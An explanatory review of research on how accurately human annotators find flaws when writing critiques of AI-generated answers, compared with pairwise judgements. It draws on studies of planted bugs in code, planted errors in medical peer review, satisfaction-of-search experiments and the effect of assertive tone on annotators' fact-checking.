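# Errors and blind spots in human-written critiques, compared with pairwise judgements

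## What writing a critique asks of an annotator

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge the programs' answers. Much of the feedback used in training comes from these annotators, and developers also use their judgements to check finished systems. In the most common task, pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one without naming any flaw. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, developers train a second program, the reward model, on many such choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

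An annotator can also write a critique, which states what is wrong with one answer, usually as a list of separate comments. Or the annotator can edit the answer directly to improve it. Unlike a comparison, both tasks require the annotator to find the flaws. Researchers have studied how well people do this, both in AI evaluation and in older practices such as peer review, code review and translation assessment.

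### One answer in three formats

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study of how people and models criticise summaries, gives an example that suits all three formats. The source text is a short story whose narrator goes adventuring with a quiet king. Its last words reveal that the king is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarise the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, adds some remarks on the king and the narrator, and never mentions a game. The study includes a critique and an edited version of the answer, and the original and edited answers form a pair to compare.

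| Format | What the annotator hands in |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The second answer is better. |
| Critique | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game. |
| Edit | The same answer, with the kingdom now located in the video game Minecraft. |

A pairwise judgement doesn't include the annotator's reason. A critique gives the reason but leaves the repair to someone else. An edit includes the repair, which takes a separate skill, but the reader has to infer what the annotator thought was wrong.

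Translation assessors use a stricter kind of critique, error marking. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, describe the leading version, Multidimensional Quality Metrics. The annotator highlights the faulty passage, picks a category from a fixed list and grades the error as major if it significantly alters the meaning of the source, or minor if it is noticeable but does not. Category and severity determine the penalty points, and a flawless segment scores zero. Such critiques contain little prose and are easy to count. But an omission, such as the missing video game, has no location in the summary to highlight. For one round of data, Saunders and colleagues therefore asked annotators to highlight the source text when a summary left something out, and the summary when it got something wrong.

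### Why written feedback seems natural

People correct each other in words every day. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of human feedback from the chipmaker Nvidia, cites colleagues who comment on a draft paper, developers who review each other's code and relatives who weigh in on a job offer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) notes that people in conversation rarely score each other's replies but constantly signal whether a reply met their needs, and that they do this unprompted with chatbots too. Ranking two machine answers to the same request is a more artificial task, since hardly anyone does it outside a laboratory or an annotation job.

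A written critique can also carry more information than a choice between two answers, which conveys at most one bit even though, as Saunders and colleagues remark, people typically spend several minutes making it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) built an early training method on this point in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. With only 100 pieces of human-written feedback, they brought a version of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to roughly human level at summarisation. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a later post on a successor method, gives an example of how ambiguous a bare preference can be. If a human prefers an attempt in which a system ran to the right and reached its goal, the system cannot tell which of the two the human liked. In the experiments in *LILO* (2025), on finding the option that best suits a decision maker, a single written statement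 could outperform 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, although the researchers caution that the effort behind the two is hard to compare.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) found that reward models trained only on an expert's scores were much less robust than those trained on the expert's full written assessments. The "expert" was a strong AI model, so the result shows how informative written feedback can be when the critic is capable, but the experiment did not measure how often human annotators are right.

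Critiques feel natural because people are used to giving them, but that does not make them accurate. Nobody checks a friend's comments on a job offer against a complete list of its problems, so people get little practice at being thorough and rarely learn what they missed. Comparative judgement, a psychometric method that Song and colleagues trace to 1927, is based on the assumption that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they assess one alone. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) treats the format of feedback as affecting both how hard it is to give and how consistent it is. Even *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* acknowledges that binary comparisons are much easier to collect than good written feedback.

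A comparison is also easier to get right by chance than a critique, since a pure guess is correct half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several leading models acted as judges, 20 to 30% of their correct choices came with a flawed critique. In one example, an AI judge compared two accounts of the French Revolution and correctly chose the first because it was better structured, but declared both factually correct. The human critic had found historical errors in the second. Human annotators may also choose well for bad reasons, and the choice alone doesn't show whether they did.

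### The steps and their errors

Writing a critique involves at least six steps: understanding the request, searching the answer for flaws, judging how serious each one is, deciding what to report, describing it, and stopping. Each step allows a different kind of error, though in practice the steps overlap and repeat.

A critic has to know what a good answer would look like before faulting the one given. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves (2025) found that programmers reviewing a colleague's change build a mental model of it, then compare the code with the solution they expected and the one they would consider ideal. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) describes reviewers orienting themselves before they read any changed code, then making repeated decisions throughout the review. A critic who misjudges what the answer should contain will fault it for the wrong things, such as criticizing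 a summary meant to cover only a story's setting for leaving out the plot. A critic who has no picture of the ideal answer will also have trouble noticing what is missing from the actual one.

The critic next searches for errors by reading the text, redoing the sums and looking up the facts. The typical mistake here is to miss an error, either because the critic never checked the passage or because they lacked the knowledge to check it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They could run the code and consult manuals, but sometimes they still did not know the particular programming library well enough. Critics can also make the reverse mistake, judging a correct statement to be wrong because they misremember the facts.

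Annotators need a scale to judge how serious a flaw is. Saunders and colleagues gave theirs four grades, from minor to critical, each about twice as severe as the one below. A critic can find the right flaw but give it the wrong grade, and a critic who sees only one answer has little to compare it with. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia let annotators look at two answers before finalising their comments on either, to prevent harsh feedback over minor issues.

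Next the critic decides what to report. A conscientious critic may pad the list to show diligence. Critics may also leave out flaws that seem too small or too obvious to mention, or that seem to fall under a comment already written. Anyone studying the critique then can't tell whether the critic missed a flaw or saw it and left it out.

Putting an observation into words is a separate skill. Saunders and colleagues instructed annotators to write specific comments that each deal with one issue, and warned against remarks such as "This answer could be better". A vague comment may rest on a sound observation that readers can't recover from it. Sometimes the annotator can't put the observation into words at all. The same researchers give the example that people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain why a given photograph of a cat does not show a dog. Annotators can use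 that kind of unspoken knowledge when they compare two answers, but they can't convey it in a critique.

Annotators can't tell from an answer whether they have found every flaw, so they have to decide when to stop looking. In one experiment, Saunders and colleagues told annotators to take enough time to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time, a target that annotators can't verify. The Nvidia annotators had to write between 2 and 10 sentences about every answer, which may well encourage padding when the answer is good. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more trivial and imaginary ones. To explain why their contractors caught fewer bugs than models did, they put short reviews first, ahead of missing knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Saunders and colleagues recorded any answer without a criticism as free of flaws, so an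 annotator who stopped before writing one gave the answer a positive label.

### Recall, precision and a worked example

Recall and precision measure a critique against a known set of flaws. Recall is the share of those flaws that the critique reports, and precision is the share of its comments that point to real flaws. A false alarm is a comment that reports a flaw that isn't there, which some papers call a hallucinated problem. A nitpick is a comment that is true but too minor to matter to the quality of the answer. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba give an example with two messages to a friend who has lost a job. The AI judge's nitpick was that "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound sombre, while the human critic objected that the other message brushed the friend's feelings aside.

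Suppose an answer has five flaws, three of them serious, and a critic writes four comments. Three comments match flaws in the table, and the fourth reports a flaw that does not exist.

| Flaw in the answer | Serious | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly wrong date | yes | yes |
| Subtle arithmetic error | yes | no |
| Missing safety warning | yes | no |
| Clumsy sentence | no | yes |
| Second clumsy sentence | no | yes |

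Recall = 3/5

Precision = 3/4

Recall on the serious flaws = 1/3

The first two figures make the critique look more useful than it is. Someone who used it to revise the answer would correct the date, polish two sentences, look for a problem that doesn't exist, and send the answer out with a wrong sum and no safety warning. The precision of 3/4 is also generous. If the clumsy sentences are too minor to matter, two of the three true comments are nitpicks, and only one comment in four was useful.

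McAleese and colleagues met the same problem when they compared critiques of faulty code. One critique might describe a serious bug correctly but add a false claim, while another offers only two quibbles, both accurate. To avoid settling such cases with a single grade, they had raters answer separate questions on a seven-point scale: whether the critique caught a particular known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a fake problem. The first two questions resemble recall. The question about fake problems concerns precision, and the one about nitpicks covers complaints that are accurate but trivial, which precision alone doesn't penalize.

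Published figures need a look at the formula behind them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, a method for training AI judges that write critiques, have a language model turn a human critique into key points. A second program then labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the AI judge's critique. With *m*, *u* and *e* for the three counts, they define

precision = *m* / (*m* + *e*)

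recall = *m* / (*m* + *u* + *e*)

Neither formula counts comments that address none of the key points. If the five flaws above are the key points, then *m* = 3, *u* = 2 and *e* = 0. Recall stays at 3/5, but precision rises from 3/4 to 1 because the imaginary flaw is no longer counted.

### How researchers know which flaws exist

Calculating recall requires knowing how many flaws an answer contains, and for most real answers nobody knows that number. Researchers get around this in several ways, each of which introduces its own distortion.

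Researchers can plant errors in the material to be critiqued. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers reasoned that many ordinary answers contain no severe flaw and that raters struggle both to verify obscure complaints and to notice what a critique has missed. A planted error gives raters something definite to look for. Saunders and colleagues did the same with prose, asking annotators to write misleading summaries along with the criticism that a careful reader ought to make. For scientific papers, *FLAWS* (2025) uses a language model to extract a paper's main claims and then insert an error that undermines one of them, since errors from a ready-made list might have no bearing on the paper's argument.

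The weakness of planted errors is that whoever plants them also decides what they look like. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for detecting false statements by language models, separates natural errors from synthetic ones, with a third class in between for real errors that researchers provoke, for instance by withholding information the model needs. It warns that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), contradictions that a language model plants in scientific papers may be worded oddly enough to stand out, and the automatic reviewers in that study all did worse on real mistakes. The planted bugs in the study by McAleese and colleagues were more severe than natural ones and harder to catch, partly because contractors had to check that a model critic (a program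 that writes critiques) missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

Planted errors can each look realistic and still, as a set, misrepresent the mix of errors people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 machine-made exercises for the work of real students, and rated the machine's errors as more plausible than genuine ones. But the machine's errors were mostly tidy faults in the logic of conditions and at the boundaries of ranges, whereas 28.3% of the students' own submissions fitted none of the named categories. McAleese and colleagues saw this problem affect their model critic, which learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. An answer with a planted error may also contain accidental ones, and a critic who reports those will seem to raise false alarms unless somebody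 checks them.

Another option is to use flaws that someone found earlier. McAleese and colleagues assembled a second set from answers to which an annotator had given a low rating while pointing out a clear problem. These flaws are natural, but recall on such a set overstates how well human critics do, because it leaves out flaws that people generally overlook. Another of their experiments gives some evidence of how much people might miss. They ran their model critic over ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless. Where it raised a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique in hand agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the critic had already picked out suspicious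 answers in the first case, but they do suggest that one annotator finding no flaws is weak evidence that an answer has none. Recent methods that treat a human critique as the standard for AI judges have a similar problem, because an AI judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the human missed, and under some formulas the finding lowers its precision.

Finally, experts can judge each criticism. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists examine reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals and judge individual criticisms for correctness and significance. This method works on natural flaws and gives a fairly direct estimate of precision. It can't measure recall, because the experts judge only the points that some reviewer raised. Their judgements can also be wrong. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer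 may be impossible to tell from a good critique of a poor one, and their annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful. McAleese and colleagues' raters often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, but agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it.

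## How many known flaws human critics find

Human critics typically find between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in experiments. Annotators who criticise short summaries and medical researchers who review journal papers both fall in that range, although the two jobs have little in common. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since experimenters decide how hard the planted errors are to find.

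### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders and colleagues chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and collected three summaries for each question about a passage. Their model wrote one, an annotator wrote another in good faith, and the same annotator wrote a third with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Six annotators who had never seen the passage criticised the summaries, two to each. One of the two worked alone, while the other also saw up to eight criticisms from the model and could accept, rewrite or ignore them. The author of the misleading summary then checked whether the critics had found the deliberate flaw and judged whether each of their criticisms was valid.

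| | Critics alone | Critics with model suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries that drew any criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Critics who worked alone missed the hidden flaw almost three times out of four. The standard error on both detection rates is about five points. These critics made 0.62 valid criticisms per summary, and 73% of their criticisms were valid, so they wrote only about 0.85 criticisms per summary in total. A fair number of them must therefore have submitted no criticisms, even though the summaries had been deliberately flawed.

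Annotators found 45% of the hidden flaws when a model gave them suggestions and 27% when they worked without it, while the share of valid criticisms hardly changed. They could evidently recognise flaws that they would have missed alone, which suggests that many had the knowledge they needed but had trouble finding the flaws. The largest increases, though, were in minor criticisms and criticisms about missing content. The model dates from 2022 and is long obsolete, so the 45% doesn't show the limit of what assistance can do.

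Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and wanted critics to cover everything at least 90% of the time, but they also told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed to write the criticisms. These instructions conflict, because a critic can't know how much reading is enough. A false sentence in a summary may look sound until the critic reaches the paragraph that contradicts it, so someone who stops halfway through the passage could miss the error. The 27% is therefore a fair estimate of what annotators find under working conditions, but people who read every passage to the end might well do better.

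### Bugs inserted into code

McAleese and colleagues tested people with more relevant skill. Their contractors reported a median of five years' Python programming experience. Some inserted subtle bugs into short programs written by ChatGPT, and others from the same pool reviewed the result. Reviewers could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review.

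Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to criticise code, reviewed the same code. Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most, though McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates only in a chart, without percentages. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

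The models found more of the bugs than people did, even though the way the researchers collected the bugs should, if anything, have favoured people. Contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a model critic had missed at least once, so bugs that models find easily were less likely to enter the set. No comparable filter removed bugs that people find easily.

McAleese and colleagues attributed the human shortfall mainly to short reviews. This is an informed opinion, based on reading the critiques in some detail rather than on an experiment. If they are right, the largest part of the gap depends more on how much a reviewer looks for and writes down than on ability. Long lists also help because every extra claim is another chance to hit the planted bug, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Some of the models' lead in recall therefore came with nitpicks and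 false alarms, and the contractors wrote far fewer of these.

In another arm of the study, contractors started from a critique the model had already filled in. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques covered serious problems much better than those of contractors working alone, but no better than the model's own critiques. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. They seldom pointed out a serious bug that the model had missed, perhaps because few were left or because a form that is already full looks finished.

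### Medical papers with deliberate errors

The longest record of planting errors to test peer review comes from medical journals. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial with some 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. All reviewers knew they were in a study. They had three weeks per paper and were unpaid, much as in ordinary reviewing. Two researchers who did not know who had written each review counted the major errors it reported, and their counts agreed closely.

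*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of 29 to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on scholarly publishing, gives the number of reviewers per paper as 418 to 522 and the standard deviation for the lowest average as 1.9, so individual reviewers differed widely. The later averages also slightly overstate reviewers' performance, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11, against 2.67 for those who stayed).

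The error that reviewers caught most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance could influence which participants received which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. This difference makes sense because people who appraise trials routinely check how participants were assigned, and they can find the answer in the methods section. To judge the context, a reviewer presumably needs knowledge that the paper doesn't supply.

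Training helped reviewers a little, but the effect didn't last. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package by post, and a control group received nothing. The table gives the average number of major errors found, out of nine.

| Group | Second paper, 2–3 months after training | Third paper, about 6 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.13 | 2.71 |
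| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. On the third, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues allowed for the reviewers' starting level and for multiple testing. The untrained control group found 0.58 more errors in the third paper than in the second, so practice or an easier paper made more than half as much difference as a day of training. Of the workshop attendees who gave an opinion, 81% expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

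Two older experiments gave similar results. In a trial published by Fiona Godlee and colleagues in 1998, BMJ reviewers received a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who sent in a report commented on two of them on average. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that number significantly. In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues reported sending an invented manuscript with ten major errors to the reviewers of an American journal of emergency medicine. About 200 reviewed it. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for a revision found 30%, and the few who recommended acceptance found 17%. Two thirds of all the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

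Reviewers who found few of the errors still reached fairly good verdicts. The BMJ papers were so poor that Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate recommendation. For the second paper, 76% of the control group recommended rejection after finding, on average, fewer than a quarter of its major errors, as did 84% and 92% of the trained groups, who found about a third. A verdict requires only enough evidence to favour one option, whereas a critique is supposed to be complete. Annotators who choose between two answers presumably benefit in the same way, since they can often pick the right one after noticing a single serious flaw in the other, but critiques by the same annotators would omit most of what needs fixing.

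Critics also look less hard for flaws when they like what they read. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the science editors' association EASE, summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had made a difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version without an effect and rated the methods higher in the other version, though the methods were identical. Critics may be similarly lenient with an AI answer whose conclusion they welcome, but the experiment tested only trial reports.

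### Planted errors against natural ones

People who plant errors usually want them to be hard to find, so low recall may reflect the difficulty of the errors as much as the critics' weakness. On the natural bugs in McAleese and colleagues' second test set, the contractors' critiques more often covered all the serious problems, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs only 63% of the time. But results on that set overstate how well people find bugs, because someone had already caught every bug in it.

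A fairer test would use natural errors that nobody selected for being easy to see. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) comes close. It used a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that had passed peer review and a later statistical re-examination by the journal. The researchers knew of 37 discrepancies in the report from their own long analysis, and readers in the study found two more. They defined a discrepancy as a pair of statements or results that cannot both be true. They asked the 260 readers, who ranged from medical students to professors, to check the tables and figures for discrepancies.

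The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies. 62% of readers found none, and only 11.5% found more than a tenth. Even the discrepancy noticed most often, a significant difference between the two patient groups before treatment began, was missed by 82% of readers. The scoring was also lenient. A reader who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table received credit for all discrepancies of that type in it. After reviewers of their manuscript objected, Cole and colleagues also dropped a class of problems that they had come to think it unfair to expect readers to spot.

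The studies differ in too many ways for the gap between 4.7% and the BMJ reviewers' 30% to show that natural errors are six times harder to find. Cole and colleagues picked this paper because it had so many discrepancies, many of them small. Half of their readers were medical students, and those who recorded their time spent a median of 20 minutes. The BMJ errors were major faults of method, which are what a reviewer of trials mainly looks for. Still, the study shows that critics can do badly even when experimenters haven't planted the errors.

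The audit of "flawless" ChatGPT answers also concerns natural errors, mostly outside code. A second annotator working without a critique rated 6% of the answers poorly. This figure relies on human judgement alone, so if the second annotator overlooks errors about as often as the first, it understates how many of the answers had serious flaws. Neither tests with planted errors nor tests with natural ones give a recall figure that would hold for AI answers in general, because planted errors can be unusually well hidden and natural ones include kinds that hardly anyone thinks to look for.

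### What makes an error subtle

A severe error can be hard to notice. The stem-cell report implied that one patient had a heart-failure grade of −24.8, on a scale with no negative grades. The error is obvious once pointed out, but none of the 260 readers noticed it. The report didn't state the grade directly, so a reader would have had to work it out.

Finding many of the report's other discrepancies also took a simple calculation. According to one table, 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a particular narrowed artery, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%. Another table listed a measure of oxygen uptake as 1,546 before treatment and 1,539 after it, but the change as −29.3. Readers have to subtract to notice that the difference is 7, and people who read a table for its message rarely do. When Cole and colleagues asked their readers afterwards what they had done, many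 said they had looked for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients. Only 30% described doing the assigned task, which was to search both of the main tables for discrepancies.

Errors are also harder to notice when they involve statements that are far apart. In the same report, patients listed in the survival analysis as having died or dropped out came back for later examinations. Each statement looks fine by itself, so a reader has to remember one while reading the other to notice the conflict. Critics of a summary constantly face this problem, because the evidence against a sentence may be anywhere in the source. None of these experiments varied the distance separately, so the number of misses it caused is unknown.

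Some errors are visible, but readers need the right knowledge to recognise them. McAleese and colleagues give an example from ordinary ChatGPT output. A user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", which looks like exactly what the user requested. But the path of a file in a neighbouring directory called /safedir-old also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open that file too. Programmers who know this bug spot it at once, but others could reread the line many times, or run the program on a few sensible examples, and find nothing wrong.

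In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had language models plant 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors were of four types and three levels of severity (subtle, clear and blatant).

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Slightly misquoted value | Method credited to the wrong source | Cited conclusion reversed |
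| Numbers | Abstract and main text differ in the second decimal | Two digits swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Missing normalisation factor | Units that make no sense |
| General | Typo | Evidence that does not exist | Abstract contradicts the main text |

The critics in this benchmark were twelve AI systems, so its detection rates don't apply to people, though they are informative about the task. Almost every system found a larger share of the errors as they went from subtle to blatant. The three strongest found between 57 and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. Zubeldia and colleagues point out that these grades are comparable only within a type of error, so a subtle typo and a subtle misquotation may not be equally hard to find.

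How many errors a system found depended heavily on whether it checked the paper or only read it. With the same model and the same detailed instructions, adding tools to run code and look things up raised the detection of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by 12 percentage points and of mathematical errors by 16. When the request was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, the system with tools read the paper, ran no calculations and found 29% of all errors. When given detailed instructions on what to check, it wrote scripts to test the numbers and found 61%. Citation errors were the hardest to find in astrophysics. The one system that always fetched and read the cited papers found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, a field whose literature the models had apparently learned better, several systems that did not fetch the cited papers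 did as well or better.

Human critics face the same requirements as language models. To detect a misquotation, they must know the cited work or open it, and to detect a wrong sum, they must do the sum themselves. An annotator given a fluent answer, limited time and a general request for feedback has little reason to do more than read. The BMJ trial suggests that a day's instruction in appraising trials changes this only a little. The trial did not test whether having a specific checklist at hand during the review would help people as much as it helped the models.

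### Who the critics were and how hard they tried

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors' critiques do not represent the best possible human performance, and that people who would have outperformed the 2024 models must exist. They chose these contractors because the same pool supplied the feedback that trained ChatGPT. Typical annotators are the right people to test when judging the quality of that feedback, but the results are much weaker evidence about what a specialist in the relevant library could find given an afternoon.

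Expertise seems to help less than one might hope. The BMJ reviewers were not novices, and the researchers chose test papers on topics that apply to all areas of health care, such as medical records and communication. In the study of the stem-cell report, readers who were not medical students found more discrepancies than the medical students, but the median for both groups was zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found 11.5% of the discrepancies. The number of discrepancies found correlated weakly with time spent (0.22) and even more weakly with the number of publications (0.13). Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research that links long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews. That fits the rest of the evidence if specific knowledge helps, such as knowing which checks a given type of study needs, and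 general seniority matters little.

Some critics may also have seen more than they reported. One reviewer who unknowingly received a paper with planted errors from the BMJ later described the experience in Times Higher Education. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look for more. The editors never asked for more, so the researchers counted the reviewer as having found three errors at most. The review had still served the journal's purpose, and the reviewer objects that the BMJ's staff treated scholarly judgement as an exercise in spotting errors.

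The objection has force for peer review, whose main product is a recommendation, but less for the other experiments. Saunders and colleagues asked for as many criticisms as possible, and the readers of the stem-cell report only had to list discrepancies. Neither group had much reason to withhold a finding, yet both missed most of the flaws. Whether a critic overlooked an error or left it out also matters little to the user of the critique, since the error goes uncorrected either way. A critic who stops searching after the first serious finds poses a different problem, because the errors missed then depend on the ones already found. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of their own reviewers stopped looking once they had enough to condemn the paper.

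## Why an obvious flaw can keep a critic from finding others

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that a doctor who had found one abnormality in an X-ray seemed more likely to miss the next, supposedly because the doctor felt satisfied and stopped looking. This became known as satisfaction of search, and Schroter and colleagues later suspected the same habit in their reviewers. Critics may also miss flaws because an answer makes a good first impression, or because the answers they read rarely contain a serious flaw. Most of the evidence comes from people who searched images or ticked boxes, so it only partly applies to written critiques.

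### Satisfaction of search

*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) reported the first laboratory test. The researchers showed readers X-rays with and without a simulated nodule (a small round spot) placed away from any real abnormality. The real abnormalities were identical in both versions, and the researchers scored only what readers reported about those. Readers detected them significantly less accurately when the nodule was there.

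In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a task that needs no medical training. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had three versions: one with an easy face, one with a well-camouflaged face, and one with both. Each participant saw only one version of each scene and had about 30 seconds per image on average.

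| | Hard face found when alone | Hard face found beside an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lay people | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Lay people found the easy face 95% of the time whether or not the scene contained another. They also gave up sooner after finding it. When they missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone in the scene and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face, not counting the time they spent reporting the first find. The effect was smaller in people who tended to keep looking after a first find, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

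Earlier studies disagree about whether radiologists miss abnormalities because they stop searching too early. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review a study in which radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but missed more. In another study, radiologists spent less time on images with two, but a 30-second limit cut them off in more than 80% of trials. Eye-tracking in that study showed that they had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so they can't have missed those by stopping before they reached them.

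The effect doesn't always replicate. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The nodule made no difference to how well the radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones (P = .93), or to how long they looked. It did make them more reluctant to report other abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed their older experiments, they found the same reluctance, along with a loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss disappeared, but suggest that training and practice in radiology may have changed.

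Some of the published effect is also an artefact of how researchers calculated it. Many studies counted only the trials in which people found the easy target first, and compared the hard target's detection rate in those trials with its rate when it appeared alone. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, point out that this excludes the trials in which the hard target happened to be easy to spot and people found it first. Suppose people find the hard target 65% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, finding one doesn't affect their chance of finding the other, and they find the easy one first in 80% of the trials where they find both. The usual calculation then gives a detection rate of just under 60% for the hard target, an apparent loss of five points even though there is no real effect. With a corrected calculation,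 the effect disappeared from two of Becker and colleagues' own data sets, but a smaller effect remained in a published one. The effect also remained after correction in the experiment with hidden faces.

Adamo and colleagues find support for the two main alternatives to early stopping as an explanation for missed second targets. People who have found one target tend to look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search, they missed more second items when these differed from the first. The first target also takes up attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen after they found it.

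All of these explanations could apply to text. A critic who has found a wrong date may check the other dates and never notice a missing safety warning. Writing a comment also interrupts the search for much longer than clicking on a face, so it could disrupt attention more. But people read text in order, whereas they can scan an image from anywhere. An obvious flaw in the last paragraph can't stop a critic from reading the earlier ones, though it may discourage a second reading. The size of the effect in images is therefore a poor guide to its size in critiques.

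### First impressions

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how people judge text from language models. Annotators read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and marked which of several types of error each one contained. Hidden instructions made the models write some answers cautiously and others assertively. Tone could also affect how many errors the answers really contained, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each error type. The table shows the share of answers marked as factually incorrect, excluding refusals.

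| Tone of the answers | Marked by annotators | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three groups of answers, annotators found the fewest factual errors in the assertive ones, where the researchers found the most. Annotators marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but these ratios don't measure recall because the totals don't show whether annotators and researchers marked the same answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased.

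Annotators were told to look facts up in Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers they checked, and median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they could look up only claims that already seemed doubtful, and an assertive tone presumably makes fewer claims seem doubtful.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with an answer the same model had written for a different one. Annotators rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither kind of error depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall opinion and let it influence each judgement.

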